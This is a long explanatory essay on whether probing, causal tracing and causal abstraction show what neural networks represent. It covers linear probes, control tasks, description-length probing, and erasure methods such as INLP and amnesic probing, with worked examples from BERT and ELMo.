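# Do probing, causal tracing and causal abstraction show what a neural network represents?

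## What would it mean for a network to represent something about its input?

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word. The output depends on a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets step by step from examples. Engineers choose this procedure, but they don't choose what the network learns, and the finished network comes with no explanation of how it works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find one by examining the network's internal activity. They often conclude that a network represents something, for example that a language model represents the syntax of a sentence, that a game-playing model represents the position on the board, or that a classifier represents a person's race.

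Claims that a network represents something rest on three kinds of test. In probing, researchers train a small separate model to predict a property from the network's internal activity. In causal tracing and related interventions, they change that activity and see how the output changes. In causal abstraction, they match parts of the network to the steps of a simpler algorithm and check whether changes to those parts have the same effects as corresponding changes to the steps. How much any of these tests can show depends on what "represents" means, and people use the word in several ways.

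### Layers, activations and directions

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, forms weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple nonlinear function (such as one that sets negative numbers to zero), and passes on a new list. The list a layer produces for a given input is its activation, and each position in the list is a neuron. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, the layers add to a running list, called the residual stream, instead of replacing it. At each word, this list starts as a numerical code for that word, and every component then adds its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes the residual stream as a shared channel.

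Real activations run to thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the geometry. Suppose that a layer's activation for one sentence is

h = (2, −1, 3).

Three numbers fix a point in three-dimensional space. A direction in that space is an arrow of length 1, say φ = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The projection of h on φ measures how far h extends along the arrow, and to get it one multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up:

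0.6 × 2 + 0 × (−1) + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6.

For a second sentence with the activation (1, 4, −0.5), the projection is 0.6 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.2. This is a weighted sum of the first and third neurons' activations, and the second neuron has a weight of zero. If, over many sentences, the projection is high when the subject is plural and low when it is singular, then φ is a direction for grammatical number. An experimenter can also add a multiple of φ to an activation and see whether the network begins to give "are" a higher probability than "is". For example, adding 2φ to the second activation gives (2.2, 4, 1.1), which raises the projection from 0.2 to 2.2.

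The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces its current popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues that made this claim. On the strong version, every feature that a network uses has its own direction; on the weak version, some do. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. Language models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version claims so little that Lee and colleagues doubt whether it should be called a hypothesis, and they want researchers to tie each claim to a particular model, layer, property and dataset. Barez and colleagues say only that linearity is a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

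A probe's result can depend on how the property is described. Lee and colleagues discuss a model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes trained to distinguish black stones from white ones were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate, which might have been taken as evidence of a nonlinear code. Probes trained to distinguish "my" stones from "your" stones reached 99 per cent at the fourth layer.

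### Three claims in one word

Machine-learning papers often call any internal activation a "representation", as *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) both point out. In that sense, any network that has internal activations represents its input, and we don't need an experiment to show that it does.

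The weakest claim worth testing is that a network's activations carry information about a property. This means that the activations vary with the property reliably enough for a probe, a predictor trained on them while the network stays fixed, to predict the property better than chance. "Decodable" is a good word for such a property because it implies nothing more. This standard is easy to meet. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) observe in *Use and usability*, a review that spans philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, that by such a standard a person's heart rate represents excitement.

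A further claim is that the network uses the information, so that altering it inside the network changes the output accordingly. Decodable information can fail this test. Baker and colleagues give the example of a subject judging the overall direction of a field of moving dots. Many parts of the nervous system may carry information about the direction while only a few contribute to the judgement. Neuroscientists single out one brain area, MT, partly because interfering with it changes what monkeys decide.

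The strongest claim is that an internal state stands for the property, which implies that the state can misrepresent it. Harding imagines a language model that judges whether sentences are grammatical and rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". We might explain this by saying that the model mistook "waltzes" for a verb. For that explanation to be right, the model must have an internal state that marks words as nouns or verbs for the rest of the network, and that state must have marked "waltzes" as a verb.

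Correlation alone cannot explain why the state's response to a noun is an error. If the state represents whatever it correlates with, then it represents verbs and the occasional noun, and there is no mistake. Baker and colleagues imagine a brain area that responds in the same way to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces. As a detector of "faces or face-like things", the area never errs. We can say that it misrepresents the outlet only if we assume that its function is to detect faces, and philosophers disagree about what could give it that function.

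### Vehicle, content and Harding's criteria

Philosophers distinguish between a representation's vehicle and its content. The vehicle is the internal state that does the representing, such as the ink on a map, the firing of a group of brain cells or a pattern of activations. The content is what the vehicle represents, such as a coastline, a predator or a plural subject. Williams and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers blur the two by using "feature" for both, so that a feature is sometimes a direction in activation space and sometimes a curve in the picture. The confusion matters because vehicle and content raise separate questions. Researchers can establish whether the vehicle is a single neuron or a direction without knowing whether the content is grammatical number or merely the letter "s" at the end of the noun.

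Harding takes the vehicle to be the whole pattern of activations that a network produces over a set of inputs, because the activation for a single input carries no information unless one knows the alternatives. In the example above, a projection of 3.6 indicates a plural subject only because other sentences yield 0.2, and because high values correspond to plural subjects and low values to singular ones. One vehicle may also carry several contents at once, such as the number of the subject and the grammatical structure of the whole sentence.

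Harding then proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The criteria are relative to a task, which Harding defines as a set of inputs and a measure of how good the outputs are.

- Information: the activations bear information about the property. Probing bears on this criterion, since a probe that succeeds on inputs it was not trained on shows that the information is there to read.
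- Use: the network uses that information to perform the task. Interventions bear on this one, whether they erase the information, patch in activations from another input (causal tracing is a variety of this) or swap matched parts of a network and an algorithm, as causal abstraction requires.
- Misrepresentation: it must be possible, at least in principle, for the activation on some input to get the property wrong. What bears on this is a corrective edit, in which the experimenter takes an input that the network handles badly, moves the activation towards the true value of the property and checks whether the output improves.

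For "waltzes", the corrective edit would shift the activation towards "noun" without changing the other information it carries. If misrepresentation explains the error, this edit must raise the probability the model gives to the sentence being grammatical. Harding remarks that research on language models has paid little explicit attention to misrepresentation. Even the most demanding version of the linear representation hypothesis, which Lee and colleagues credit to Park and colleagues, requires only that a linear probe can measure a concept and that adding a vector can change it. These requirements cover information and use, but not error.

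Harding offers the criteria as building blocks that several kinds of theory of representation share, not as a complete theory. Real experiments only approximate the ideal tests, because no one can check that an edit has left every other property unchanged. The evidence for a representation therefore comes in degrees.

### The input and what the input is about

A network can re-encode its input without representing any interesting property of it. For example, a layer that shuffles the pixels of a cat photograph according to a fixed rule loses no information, and a predictor powerful enough to undo the shuffle could still find the cat. But the layer has done nothing towards telling cats from other things. Baker and colleagues offer the retina as a real case. Its signals contain the identity of the object in view, since the brain has little else to go on, but a simple readout can recover that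 identity only after a great deal of further processing.

Processing a signal can preserve or destroy the information in it but, by a theorem of information theory, cannot add any. So when a property becomes easier to read in a network's later layers, those layers have put existing information about the input into a form that a simple operation can extract. A layer can represent a sentence just by preserving most of the information in it, but for the layer to represent the subject as plural, the network must have done some of the processing needed to identify plural subjects. A very flexible probe can do that processing itself and make it look as if the network did, so researchers restrict their probes and run controls on them.

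A second gap lies between the input and what the input is about. Certain cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Their activity correlates with edges in the image, with boundaries between objects in the world and with surface texture, so correlation alone doesn't show which of these the cells represent. The same problem arises for image classifiers. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay for interpretability researchers, asks whether a vision model represents dogs or just "fluffy looking things".

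It is easy to overlook the difference between a fact about a text, such as that "waltzes" is a noun in a particular sentence, and a fact about what the text describes, such as that a doctor is male. Harding describes a language model that reads "The doctor told the patient she was unwell" and names the patient as the one who was unwell; with "he" in place of "she", it names the doctor. A natural explanation is that the model represents the doctor as male, and Harding notes that attempts to remove bias by editing a model's internal states assume something like this. Harding sidesteps the dispute over whether a model that has only seen text can have states about doctors, and not just about the word "doctor", by treating representation as relative to a stipulated task.

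### What hangs on the answer

Linguists have long argued over whether syntax is a system in its own right, separate from meaning and from the statistics of word use. Language models seem to offer new evidence, if we can tell whether they represent syntax. The introduction to *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) shows how easily the meaning of "represent" can shift. It states that the models' activations "explicitly represent the syntactic structures long theorized by linguists", because probes can use the distance between two words' activations to recover how far apart the words are in the syntactic tree. Shortly afterwards, it says it is unclear whether such probes find abstract syntax or rely on heuristic and statistical factors. Both statements can be true only if "represent" in the first means no more than "make decodable".

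A probe can recover syntactic information from a model's activations even when the model answers questions about that syntax incorrectly. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) compares sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave", where John is the one who leaves, with "John told Mary to leave", where Mary is. Choosing the nearest noun gives the right answer for "told" but the wrong one for "promised". On the "promised" type, a small Qwen3 model answered correctly 25 per cent of the time, where guessing would yield 50 per cent, while a linear probe recovered the right person from its activations about 90 per cent of the time. A much larger Qwen3 model chose the right paraphrase of such sentences 58 per cent of the time, while the probe scored 100 per cent.

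The test set has only 24 sentences of this type across three languages, and the probe's score is its best over many layers, which inflates it. But other studies have also found a gap between what probes extract and how models perform. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) examined 32 models and found that the syntactic features probes extract fail to predict how the models do on targeted tests of syntax. Linguists will describe the same model in opposite ways depending on whether they treat the probe's success or the model's answers as the evidence that it knows syntax.

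In auditing, a sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that a decision should not depend on. A proxy is an input feature that correlates with a sensitive attribute and can affect the decision in its place. For example, a postcode may correlate with race.

Suppose a firm scores job applications with a neural network. The form does not ask for race, but an auditor trains a probe on the network's activations and finds that race is decodable. This may mean very little, because applications contain names, schools and addresses, and any layer that re-encodes the application will carry whatever information about race these contain. If the auditor then alters the information the probe found and the scores change, the finding is more serious, although the alteration may also have disturbed information about postcodes. Some internal state would have to stand for race before it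 made sense to say that the network got an applicant's race wrong and lowered their score because of it.

An auditor who reports after the first step that the model "represents race" accuses the firm of something the probe did not show. If the auditor instead looks for a state that stands for race, finds none and clears the model, its scores may still vary with postcode. Harding also allows that when two properties are so closely correlated that no intervention can change one without the other, it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent.

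## What does a successful probe show?

Probing needs only a trained network, labelled inputs and a classifier, so it is easy to run. Interpreting a good score is much harder, because the score depends on the probe and its training examples as well as on the network.

### How a probe works

Belinkov's critical review *Probing Classifiers* describes probing in terms of two models. The original network f maps an input x to an output y, and fₗ(x) is its activation at layer l. The probe g maps fₗ(x) to a property z. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, give the example of a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. A researcher could use a probe to find out whether the network's activations carry the tense of a sentence's main verb.

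1. Freeze f, so that its weights stay as training left them.
2. Collect sentences and label each with the tense of its main verb.
3. Run the sentences through f and record the activation at layer l.
4. Train g on some of these pairs of activation and label. The probe may be linear, which means that it computes one weighted sum per label and picks the label with the highest. It may also be a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with layers of its own.
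5. Measure g's accuracy on the held-out pairs.

The held-out sentences should also contain different verbs from the training sentences. Otherwise a probe could score well by memorizing that "walked" is past tense. Ravichander and colleagues split their vocabulary to prevent this.

Suppose a probe's accuracy is 87.8 per cent. Belinkov asks whether that is high or low, which we can't judge without a comparison. Researchers compare it with the score from always guessing the most common label, from a probe trained on word vectors that ignore context, or from a probe trained on a network with random weights. For an upper limit, they may use human accuracy or the accuracy of a model trained directly to predict z from x.

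Probes can score almost as well on untrained layers as on trained ones. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained linear probes to label words with their parts of speech, using activations from the language model ELMo. The probes scored 97.2 per cent on ELMo's first contextual layer and 96.6 per cent on its second. When the researchers kept ELMo's word vectors but put untrained layers on top, the score was still 96.3 per cent, so by this measure training the layers above the word vectors had added less than one percentage point.

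### What a failed probe leaves open

A low score shows only that this kind of probe, trained on this many examples, didn't find the property as the researcher labelled it, though researchers have often taken it to mean that the property is absent from the layer. The Othello probes described earlier did poorly or well on the same activations depending on how the researchers labelled the stones.

A probe's failure is informative when the same kind of probe succeeds elsewhere. If a linear probe fails at layer 3 and succeeds at layer 8, the layers in between have made the property easier to read. But if the probe fails at every layer, the network may still use the property, because its nonlinear steps can extract things that a linear probe can't. An auditor whose probe fails to find race in a network's activations therefore can't conclude that the network ignores race.

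### Every layer carries the whole input

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised a more basic objection. They treat probing as an attempt to estimate mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation R reduces uncertainty about the property T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about T, in bits, before R is known, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, H(T) is 1 bit. Suppose a probe gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on every held-out sentence. Its cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct answer, is then about 0.15 bits. The true remaining uncertainty can't be larger than this, so the activations carry at least 0.85 bits about number. A better probe would raise that lower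 bound. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that, to measure how much information is there, researchers should use the most accurate probe available, however complex.

But we already know how much information about T a perfect probe would find. By the data-processing inequality mentioned earlier, a network's activations carry at most as much information about T as the sentence S does. If no two sentences produce the same activations, S can be recovered from the activations, so the inequality also holds in the other direction and the two amounts are equal. A perfect probe would therefore only measure how much information sentences carry about T, which is a property of the language rather than the network.

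Pimentel and colleagues assumed that no two sentences produce the same activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) has since proved this for decoder-only transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Several components of a transformer are not injective (normalisation, for instance, maps many vectors to one), so many researchers had assumed that the whole network loses information.

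The proof concerns the distance between the final activations that two different prompts produce at the last word. This distance varies smoothly with the weights, in a technical sense that allows only two possibilities. Either it is zero for all weights, or the weights that make it zero form a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing weights for which the two activations differ. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same final activation. Training doesn't make the activations equal either, because steps of gradient descent, the usual training procedure, can't move a region that has volume into a set that has none. Since the network computes its final activation from those of each earlier layer, the activations of every earlier layer, taken over all the words of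 the prompt, must also differ.

"Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible" also tested six language models for collisions, which are different prompts that produce the same activation. It compared about 5 billion pairs from 100,000 prompts and found none. The paper also gives an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the activations of a single layer. The algorithm tries candidate tokens (words or pieces of words) one position at a time until the activation matches. On GPT-2 Small, it reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without an error, taking 28 seconds on average.

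The theorem requires smooth activation functions, and it doesn't rule out a network built by hand to give two prompts the same representation, for example by assigning two words identical vectors. It also covers only prompts, which are sequences drawn from a fixed vocabulary. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers are not invertible in the strict mathematical sense and calls them invertible only when the inputs are restricted in this way. These limits matter little for probing, since researchers probe with prompts.

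So every property that a prompt determines is present, in principle, in every layer of such a network. This is true even before training, because the proof covers random weights. Nikolaou and colleagues see their result as good for probing because, they write, missing information is not the reason a probe fails. But by the same argument, we learn nothing new from a successful probe if it shows only that the information is present.

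How easy the information is to extract can differ between layers, and between trained and untrained networks. The recovery algorithm had to run the network on one candidate word after another, whereas a linear probe needs only one weighted sum per label. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a network may make syntax easier to extract, but in 2020 they knew of almost no attempt to define ease of extraction.

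Their own experiments show why a definition was needed. They probed BERT, a language model from Google, in eleven languages and compared it with fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context. BERT did better on parts of speech in only five languages. It did better in all eleven on dependency labels, which mark grammatical relations such as subject and object, but by 12 per cent at most. For Turkish parts of speech, the probe on BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty and the probe on fastText left 0.23. These can't be the true amounts, because BERT's activation determines the word and hence its fastText vector, so it can't contain less information than that vector. The comparison reflected how hard the information was for a probe to learn from a limited training set.

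### Random labels and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang designed a control task to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept that tag for every occurrence of the word, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. Because these tags have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

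On ELMo's first contextual layer, three probes that were almost equally accurate turned out to be very different in selectivity.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP gains a tenth of a percentage point on the real task and over twenty points on the meaningless one. A probe of this kind can learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy on the real task is poor evidence about what ELMo represents.

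Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe is more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer and that probes there use it as a shortcut to the tag. Selectivity is lower still on the untrained layers, at 20.6, although accuracy is about the same as on the second layer.

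Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalises probes for memorising, when knowing a language involves a good deal of memorising. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity seemed to be misleading. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.48 per cent on the control task, which uses random tags. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on a control task. This doubt seems justified, because the task depends on telling words apart, and the activations contribute to that.

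Control tasks were designed for properties of single words, and Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to design them for whole sentences. The general method is to find a shortcut the probe might take and build random labels that the probe can predict only by taking it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model (an AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

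### Counting the bits

A control task compares a probe's performance on two sets of labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) instead measures how much effort it takes to reach a given performance on one set. In its setup, Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. With 45 equally likely tags and no model, each label takes log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits. If Alice and Bob share a probe that gives the correct tag a probability of 0.99, the label takes −log₂ 0.99, or about 0.014 bits. The total also includes the bits needed for Bob to get the probe.

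Voita and Titov give two ways to count the bits Alice needs to send Bob the labels when both already have the activations. In the variational code, she sends the probe's weights along with the labels, and weights that need less precision take fewer bits. In the online code, she sends only labels, in growing blocks. She sends the first 0.1 per cent with no model, and she and Bob each train the same probe on them. She uses that probe to encode the labels up to 0.2 per cent of the dataset, both retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat this until all the labels are sent. If the activations are well organised by part of speech, the probe predicts well after training on few labels, so the remaining labels take fewer bits.

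On ELMo's first contextual layer, an MLP probe scored 97.5 per cent on real tags and 91.9 per cent on random ones. The variational code needed 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones, and the online code gave similar figures. On the word vectors below that layer, the probe was less accurate on real tags (93.7 per cent) than on random ones (96.3 per cent), but the real tags still had a shorter description length (163 kilobits against 267). When Voita and Titov tried ten probe sizes on these vectors, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight cases, while description length ranked them correctly in all ten.

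Description length also distinguishes trained networks from untrained ones. In a second set of experiments, part-of-speech accuracy on ELMo's first layer was 97.8 per cent with trained weights and 95.7 per cent with random weights, but the description was 30 per cent longer with random weights. Description length therefore comes closer than accuracy to measuring the effect of training. Belinkov also cites a study by Lovering and colleagues in which a network's predictions tended to follow properties with short descriptions. This is a correlation, but it suggests that how easily a property can be extracted is related to whether the network uses it.

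### Decodable without being useful

Even if a property is easy to extract, the network may not have needed it. Ravichander and colleagues tested this by training networks on tasks for which a chosen property was useless. They used sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one network only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied in this training set, so it couldn't help with the task. They trained a second network on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs, then probed both networks for tense.

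The probe scored 82.8 per cent on the first network and 82.9 per cent on the second, where guessing would give 50. These figures are for one of the four designs tested, and the others gave similar results. Holding constant whether the subject (or the object) was singular or plural made little difference.

Much of this information came from the word vectors that both networks started with, which had already been trained on other text. When the networks started with random word vectors instead, the scores dropped to 63.1 and 63.8 per cent, still above chance and still nearly equal.

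In an artificial version of the experiment, a network's task was to detect whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" at random into half the strings, which did not affect the answer. A probe could still detect whether a string contained a "c" with accuracy well above chance. It was less accurate on smaller networks, although they performed the main task equally well, which suggests that networks with spare capacity retain irrelevant information. All these networks were small and predate most current language models, but the result shows that a probe's success does not establish that the network needed the property.

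### Reading the neighbours

A probe may also recover a property indirectly, from other information in the activation. Syntactic probes usually receive the activation for one word at a time, and researchers have argued that such a probe can't work out the syntax because it can't compare words. *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2020) tested this assumption by training probes to identify a word's neighbours from that word's activation alone.

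In BERT's third layer, the probe identified the next word correctly 62.3 per cent of the time, from a vocabulary of 8,282 words. It identified the previous word 51.2 per cent of the time at the best layer. The best score was 24.2 per cent for words two steps away and 14.7 per cent for words three steps away. In the layer that holds only word vectors, the scores were between 6 and 12 per cent.

A probe that can read neighbouring words from an activation could work out a good deal of syntax on its own. In "love is blind", the next word, "is", would be enough to show that "love" is a noun. A probe that reads "is" from the activation for "love" could therefore give the correct tag even if the network never sorted words into nouns and verbs. Kunz and Kuhlmann call this the context-only hypothesis and ask anyone who claims to have found linguistic structure to rule it out. They argue that the usual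 baselines can't do so, though they haven't shown that probes actually work this way.

Control tasks can't show whether a representation encodes a property or the probe works it out from neighbouring words. The random tag depends on the word alone, so neighbouring words help the probe on the real task but not on the control task, and the probe looks selective. Barez and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that high selectivity shows that a representation genuinely encodes the property. It shows only that the probe did more than memorise words. A short description length is somewhat better evidence, because a probe that worked from neighbours would have to learn many associations between words and tags, which would lengthen the description. But the description would also be shorter if the network stored the neighbours in a form that the probe could easily use.

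### Linear probes and the decoder's dictum

The best argument for linear probes is that they take a weighted sum of activations, which is also how a later layer begins processing the activations it receives. If a linear probe can read tense from an activation, then a neuron in a later layer could read it in one step, given suitable weights. A linear probe's success therefore shows that the property is available to later layers, whereas a large MLP may succeed by doing several layers' worth of computation itself.

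However, even a linear probe can have many weights. On an ELMo layer of 1,024 neurons, a linear probe for 45 tags has over 46,000, and the one in the table memorised enough to get 71.2 per cent of the random tags right. Linear probes may also miss information that a layer encodes nonlinearly. When Hewitt and Liang trained probes to find the word on which each word in a sentence depends, the bilinear probe (the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words) scored 89.0 per cent and an MLP with two hidden layers scored 93.9. The MLP may have scored higher because it found syntax that ELMo encodes nonlinearly, or because it worked out the syntax itself. Above all, even if later layers could read a property in one step, they may never do so.

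Neuroscientists have had the same argument about brains. In multivariate pattern analysis, they train a classifier to predict what a person is looking at from a pattern of brain activity. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) call the inference usually drawn from this the "decoder's dictum". It holds that if information can be decoded from a pattern of activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. They argue that the dictum is false and that decodability is a poor guide to what neural activity represents, though they also propose ways to improve the inference. In *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, De Brigard likewise denies that the method can show which patterns represent the categories from which experimenters choose their stimuli.

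On a common view in neuroscience, a pattern of activity represents something only if its function is to pass information about that thing to other regions, which use it to guide behaviour. The experimenter's classifier is not one of those regions. Similarly, a linear probe stands in for a later layer of an artificial network, but the experimenter adds it and trains it on labels that the network may never have received. Researchers who study artificial networks do have an advantage, since they can erase or alter the information the probe found and see whether the output changes.

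### When the probe finishes the computation

A probe can succeed on what is largely a copy of the input, and networks that combine uncertain evidence are an unusually clear example. Suppose that two instruments with bell-shaped errors estimate the same quantity. One reads 10 with a variance of 1, and the other reads 14 with a variance of 3. The Bayesian answer weights each reading by its reliability (1 divided by the variance), so the best estimate is 11, with a variance of 0.75. These two numbers describe the posterior, which is the distribution of belief after both readings.

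*Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback* (2016) reports that ordinary networks, trained only to give good estimates, learn to encode how uncertain those estimates are. To test this, the researchers froze a trained hidden layer and connected it to a new network that also received a third reading. The new network could combine all three readings optimally only if the frozen layer carried the variance of the first two. But a layer that copied its four input numbers would pass this test too, because the new network could compute the posterior from them.

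A more recent study, *Distinguishing probabilistic from non-probabilistic neural representations*, was designed to tell these cases apart. Its networks learned to combine cues and to convert positions from one coordinate system to another, and a probe could recover the Bayesian posterior from their hidden layers. The study then tested whether the layers had discarded information the task doesn't need. In the example above, two readings of 11, each with a variance of 1.5, lead to the same posterior as the original pair. A layer that had compressed its input perfectly for the task would respond identically to both pairs, while a copy of the input would keep them distinct. The networks did not compress their inputs in this way, and the study describes their processing as closer to re-representing the input than to probabilistic computation.

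Perfect compression would be too strict a standard for a language model, since a transformer never gives two prompts exactly the same activation. But we can still ask how much computation is left to the probe. *When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025) compares trained networks with two reference codes, a "copycat" that reproduces the input and a code built to represent probabilities, and measures how well a linear probe recovers the posterior compared with a nonlinear one. In the cue-combination task, the comparison is uninformative because a linear probe succeeds even on the copycat. In the coordinate-conversion task, the posterior was easier to decode linearly from the trained networks than from the copycat, but harder than from the probabilistic code. However, the gap between linear and nonlinear probes was not significantly different from the gap in untrained networks. In a third task,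 Kalman filtering (tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements), the study found no support even for a weak form of probabilistic representation.

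## Does the network use the information that a probe finds?

Researchers can turn a probe into a causal test by changing the activation it is applied to and letting the network finish its computation. They can remove the property from the activation, or push the activation along the probe's direction until the probe's prediction changes. If the network uses the property, removing it should worsen the network's performance, and pushing the activation should change the output to match the new prediction.

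### Removing a direction and pushing along it

Suppose a linear probe reads grammatical number from a direction φ of length 1. To remove what it reads from an activation h, one subtracts the part of h that lies along φ:

h′ = h − (h · φ)φ,

where h · φ is the projection of h on φ. In the earlier example, h was (2, −1, 3) for a plural subject, φ was (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the projection was 3.6. Subtracting 3.6φ, which is (2.16, 0, 2.88), leaves (−0.16, −1, 0.12), whose projection on φ is zero. The activation for the singular subject, (1, 4, −0.5), had a projection of 0.2 and becomes (0.88, 4, −0.66), whose projection is also zero. The probe can no longer tell the two apart.

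Pushing instead adds a multiple of φ to the activation. If the network uses φ to determine grammatical number, a large enough push on the singular activation should make "are" more probable than "is".

Belinkov describes two studies whose conclusions seem to disagree but are compatible, since a network may use some decodable properties and not others. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's activations, and the model got better at sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement. They concluded that probes can find features the model uses. A later study removed properties from activations and concluded that probes don't always find such features.

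### Erasing by repeated projection

One projection is rarely enough. In the example, the second neuron is still −1 for the plural subject and 4 for the singular one. If that difference held over many sentences, a new probe could read number from the second neuron alone. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore repeat the projection, in a method they call iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They train a linear classifier and project the activations onto its nullspace, the set of vectors to which it gives a score of zero. They then train another classifier on the result, and continue until no linear classifier does better than guessing the most common label.

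Ravfogel and colleagues tried INLP on word vectors, with words labelled by whether they leaned male or female. A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly at first and scored 49.3 per cent after 35 rounds, but a small nonlinear network still recovered the label 85 per cent of the time. Information is therefore erased only for a given class of probes and over a given dataset. They point out that a linear probe may fail to read gender across a whole set of biographies and still succeed on the nurses' biographies alone.

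### Amnesic probing

The removal study in Belinkov's comparison is *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020). It asks which linguistic properties BERT uses to predict words:

1. Train a linear probe to check that the property is decodable.
2. Remove the property from the activations with INLP.
3. Let BERT predict words from what remains, and measure the loss of accuracy.
4. Remove the same number of random directions instead, and compare the damage.

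The fourth step is needed because almost any large change to an activation makes BERT's predictions worse. There is evidence that BERT uses the property only if removing it does more harm than removing random directions. In the main experiment, the researchers altered BERT's last layer. BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy was 94 per cent before the alteration.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
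|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probes predicted phrase boundaries well (guessing the most common label would score about 59 per cent), but removing these properties did no harm. Dependency labels had the least accurate probe, yet removing them did the most harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the effect of removal.

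Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation. The number of directions removed also varied from 22 to 738, which Elazar and colleagues say makes it hard to rank the properties by importance. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, because one clear case is enough to show that a property can be decodable at a layer without the network using it there.

BERT may still use phrase boundaries elsewhere. In a second set of experiments, the researchers hid the word to be predicted and removed properties from earlier layers. Removing phrase boundaries made the predictions somewhat worse, mostly in the middle layers. If we remove a property at only one layer, we can't tell whether the network has already used it in an earlier one.

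In other experiments with hidden words, removing information about parts of speech cut BERT's accuracy on conjunctions from 78 to 4 per cent, but on nouns only from 43 to 34. BERT also began to predict content words in place of small grammatical words, such as "rotate" for "and" and "final" for "a". One would expect such mistakes from a model that lacked information about parts of speech.

### Erasing with less damage

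BERT represents each word with 768 numbers, so removing 738 directions to erase dependency labels also destroys nearly everything else. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated the experiment for three of the six properties in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025). In their INLP runs, removing random directions reduced accuracy more than removing dependency labels did (to 4.7 per cent, against 8.7) and more than removing fine parts of speech did (to 4.9 per cent, against 14.6). By the standard of amnesic probing itself, these runs gave no evidence that BERT used either property.

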